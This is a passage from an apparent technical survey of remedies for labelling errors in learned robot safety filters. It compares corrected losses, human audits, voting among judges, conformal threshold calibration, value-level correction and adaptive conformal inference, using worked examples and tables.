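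*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss to error rates that vary between images. In this example, the two rates for contacts are 1 and 0.048, which add up to more than 1 and so break an assumption that Natarajan and colleagues make. Knowing the exact rates would still allow a correction, but it would amplify variation about 21 times, and the designer would first have to know which kinds of image the judge gets wrong.

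Research outside robotics suggests the problem is common. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that a language model's wrong labels concentrate on a few plausible alternatives, which makes them particularly hard to handle. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), methods that estimate error rates did much worse when errors depended on the image than when they were uniformly random.

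Many later methods use forward correction, which adjusts the network's prediction instead of the loss. If the network gives an image a probability p of showing a failure, the judge is expected to flag it with probability 0.048 + 0.516p, and training compares this probability with the judge's actual answer. At p = 0.9 the chance of a flag is only 51 per cent, so a missing flag is weak evidence against a failure. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a network this way and then blends its predictions with the original labels. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) warns that accuracy can still fall late in training, even when the error rates are known exactly, because the network begins to fit the wrong labels.

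Exact labelling error rates are rarely available. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck for using such corrections in practice, and *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) still considers the rates difficult to estimate accurately. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels, and found that moderately wrong rates usually did little harm.

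### Human audits and votes

A person can correct labels directly, but the benefit depends on which images they check. Checking all 100 or so flagged images corrects the 43 false alarms but none of the 44 missed failures, which are scattered among 900 images labelled safe. A person checking these at random would have to look at about 21 to find one missed failure.

If the judge reports how confident it is, the person can check its least certain answers first. This works only if the judge tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. That may be the case, since one detector in the previous section often described the doubtful point in its reasoning before answering "success". But a judge that never detects contacts won't report lower confidence when it misses one.

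Estimating the error rates still requires a large random sample. If a person checks 100 random images labelled safe and finds 5 failures, the true share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. The judge's catch rate could then be anywhere from 36 to 79 per cent.

*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that partly automates label correction. It separates suspicious labels from apparently clean ones, models how the errors depend on the image, and replaces each suspicious label with the most probable correct one. It may not flag a mistake that the judge makes every time.

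Voting among several judges needs no human labour. The table assumes three judges whose errors are independent and occur at the rates in the example, and a person who makes no mistakes.

| Labelling method | Failures missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Images a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 44 | 43 | 0 |
| One judge, person checks flags | 44 | 0 | 100 |
| Majority of three judges | 40 | 6 | 0 |
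| Flag from any of three judges | 8 | 123 | 0 |
| Flag from any of three, person checks flags | 8 | 0 | 215 |

A majority vote removes most false alarms but hardly any missed failures, because each judge catches only slightly more than half of all failures. If each judge caught less than half, a majority vote would catch fewer failures than one judge alone. Accepting a flag from any judge suits a safety filter better, especially if a person then checks the flags.

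Real judges share some of their errors, so the true gains will be smaller. The majority vote of three detectors on finished attempts, described in the previous section, raised balanced accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.78. No voting rule can correct for contacts that all three judges overlook. People also disagree about some images, so even the last row wouldn't reach zero false alarms in practice.

### Calibrating the classifier's threshold

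Conformal calibration leaves the trained classifier unchanged and moves the threshold at which its output counts as safe. Nath and colleagues calibrate theirs on failed images only. With n such images and a tolerated miss rate α, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on n failed images that were not in its training data.
2. Replace every negative output with zero, since the classifier already has those images right.
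3. Sort the results and take the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Treat a state as safe only if its output is above that number.

Suppose the outputs for nine failed images are −0.9, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With the threshold at zero, the classifier misses the last three. For α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest output is 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.3 means the classifier misses only the last image.

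The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If a new failed image comes from the same source as the other nine, its output is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted order. The classifier misses the image only if its output takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 20 per cent. This argument works for any classifier, but a poor one needs a higher threshold and so counts more safe states as failed. A stricter target requires more failed images. For α = 0.01, with fewer than 99 failed images, the threshold is infinite and every state counts as failed.

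The guarantee applies to images labelled "failed", whether or not the label is right. In the running example, a designer might calibrate on the judge's 100 flagged images with α = 0.1. The threshold must then cover about 90 of them, but only 56 are real failures, so it must also cover at least 33 of the 43 falsely flagged safe images. If the false flags fell on safe images at random, the classifier would treat about 77 per cent of all safe states as failures.

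If a person removed the false flags before calibration, the threshold would cover 90 per cent of the failures that the judge can recognise. But if the judge misses every contact, the calibration set contains none, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The assured catch rate over all failures would then be 90 per cent of the 56.4 per cent that the judge does recognise, or about 51 per cent. Calibration doesn't correct errors that its labels share with the training labels.

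Nath and colleagues labelled images with a rule in the simulator, so their results don't show how well calibration works when a judge makes labelling errors. They do show that a calibrated classifier isn't enough when the world model's predictions are wrong. Their full planner keeps a safety distance around each predicted path, which they set with a second calibration, on the prediction errors. When they removed this distance but kept the classifier's constraint, the share of safe runs fell from 94 per cent to between 25 and 31 per cent in the gripper task, and from 100 per cent to between 69 and 78 per cent in the rope task. Their theorem about whole paths covers only the prediction errors. The classifier has a separate guarantee, which applies to one new failed image at a time.

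The assumption that new failures come from the same source is less likely to hold with a reachability filter, because its fallback policy tends to steer towards missed failures. The 20 per cent in the small example applies to a failure drawn at random, not to one that an optimiser has selected. Calibrating the threshold also doesn't bound errors in the value function, as the *AnySafe* results showed.

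### Raising the level of the value function

Another option is to test the finished value function by running its own fallback policy. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, look for the highest learned value from which that policy still fails:

c = max of V̂(s) over all states s from which the fallback fails

The filter then treats a state as safe only if V̂(s) is above c. If failure is unavoidable from a state, the fallback fails from there too, so by definition the state's value is at most c and the filter rejects it.

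Nobody can test every state, so the method draws N random states with values above the current level and simulates the fallback from each. If any run fails, the level rises to the highest value among the failed starts, and the method draws a new sample. It stops when a whole sample contains no failure. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the accepted states are unsafe. Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 simulated runs per round. The method usually stopped within three or four rounds.

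One test of the correction used a simulated car like the one in the first section. For a deliberately undertrained network, the level rose to 0.37. For a well-trained network it was −0.0016, so the correction slightly enlarged the safe set. With three cars avoiding each other, which takes nine state variables, the correction shrank the safe set by 26 per cent. In a check of a million accepted states, about five led to a collision.

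Using a single level for all states excludes more states than necessary if the errors are concentrated in one region. The undertrained network's errors occurred mostly at one heading of the car, but the correction reduced the safe set at every heading. Lin and Bansal therefore trained a second network to predict where the fallback would perform badly, sorted the states into ten groups by its output, and corrected each group separately. This enlarged the accepted set by 35 per cent.

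The method needs a simulator and a correct verdict on every run. Lin and Bansal judged runs by the exact distance to the obstacle. The judge from the running example would wrongly flag about 3,600 of 75,683 safe runs as unsafe. The highest value among so many flagged runs would be close to the highest value anywhere, so the filter would reject almost every state. If the judge instead missed every contact, contacts would never raise the level.

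Correct verdicts would expose the missed contacts, but raising the level far enough to exclude the states just before those contacts could also exclude most of the completely safe states. This can happen because a value function trained on labels that omit contacts may give both kinds of state nearly the same value. Retraining with better labels would then make more sense than correcting the level.

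### Adapting the threshold while the robot runs

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts the filter during operation. Before each step, the value network predicts how safe the proposed action is. After the step, the filter encodes the new camera image and recalculates that value with the discounted backup. The shortfall is the amount by which the recalculated value is lower than the predicted one.

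ACoFi keeps a list of past shortfalls and demands a safety allowance q that would have covered most of them. The task policy may act only if its predicted value exceeds q plus a small fixed amount. With a target error rate α of 20 per cent, q starts near the 80th percentile of the list. A running rate αₜ then moves the percentile:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest shortfall exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which raises the percentile by four points, and a step without an error lowers the percentile by one point. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. After many errors, the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

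Over a long run, the share of errors must approach 20 per cent. If αₜ starts at its target, the share after T steps differs from 20 per cent by at most 17/T, which is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. A three-second lift of the candy bag has only 45 steps, so the bound allows errors in up to 58 per cent of them. A bound on the long-run average also offers little protection when a single spill can't be undone.

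Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold on a simulated car and on a harder driving task with randomly placed obstacles. The table gives averages per run. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is below the required level, so the unsafe-step figures are not counts of collisions.

| Task | Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
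| Simple car, about 600 steps | Fixed threshold | 1.2 | 10.2 | 5 |
| Simple car, about 600 steps | ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.3 | 5 |
| Random obstacles, 1,000 steps | None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Random obstacles, 1,000 steps | Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Random obstacles, 1,000 steps | ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Random obstacles, 1,000 steps | ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

In the harder task, ACoFi cut the unsafe steps by about three quarters at α = 0.2 without using the fallback more often. Both filters still kept the robot from reaching most of its goals. When random disturbances affected the simple car's speed and steering, ACoFi's advantage was smaller, with 2.4 unsafe steps against 3.4 for the other filter.

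ACoFi needs no labels during operation, only the next image, so it can't detect a labelling error. The prediction and the recalculated value both depend on the same margin. If that margin is positive during a contact, the two can agree perfectly while the arm pushes a bottle off the table. The shortfall is then zero, and the filter may become less cautious. Huriot and colleagues used the true distance to the nearest obstacle as the margin, so their tests contained no wrong labels.

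### Which error each remedy reduces

| Remedy | Main error reduced | Cost in caution | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected or weighted loss | Random labelling errors of both types | Small if the error rates are right | Error rates for each class |
| Person checks flags | False alarms | None | About 100 checks per 1,000 images |
| Majority vote | Mostly false alarms | None | Judges with different errors |
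| Flag from any judge | Missed failures | False alarms rise from 43 to 123 | Judges with different errors |
| Conformal threshold | Missed failures of kinds in the calibration set | Refuses more safe states, most of all with a poor classifier | Correctly labelled failures |
| Level correction | Unsafe states with too high a value | Up to 26% of the safe set in tests | A simulator and correct verdicts |
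| ACoFi | Predictions that prove too optimistic | Fallback use doubled in one task, hardly changed in another | The next image |

For a robot with many options, missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms, as the corridor example showed. The easiest remedies mostly reduce false alarms, so they are a poor first choice for such a robot unless something else finds the missed failures. Finding a failure that the judge always misses requires evidence from outside its labels, such as a person checking images labelled safe, a judge with different weaknesses, or a force sensor that registers the contact.
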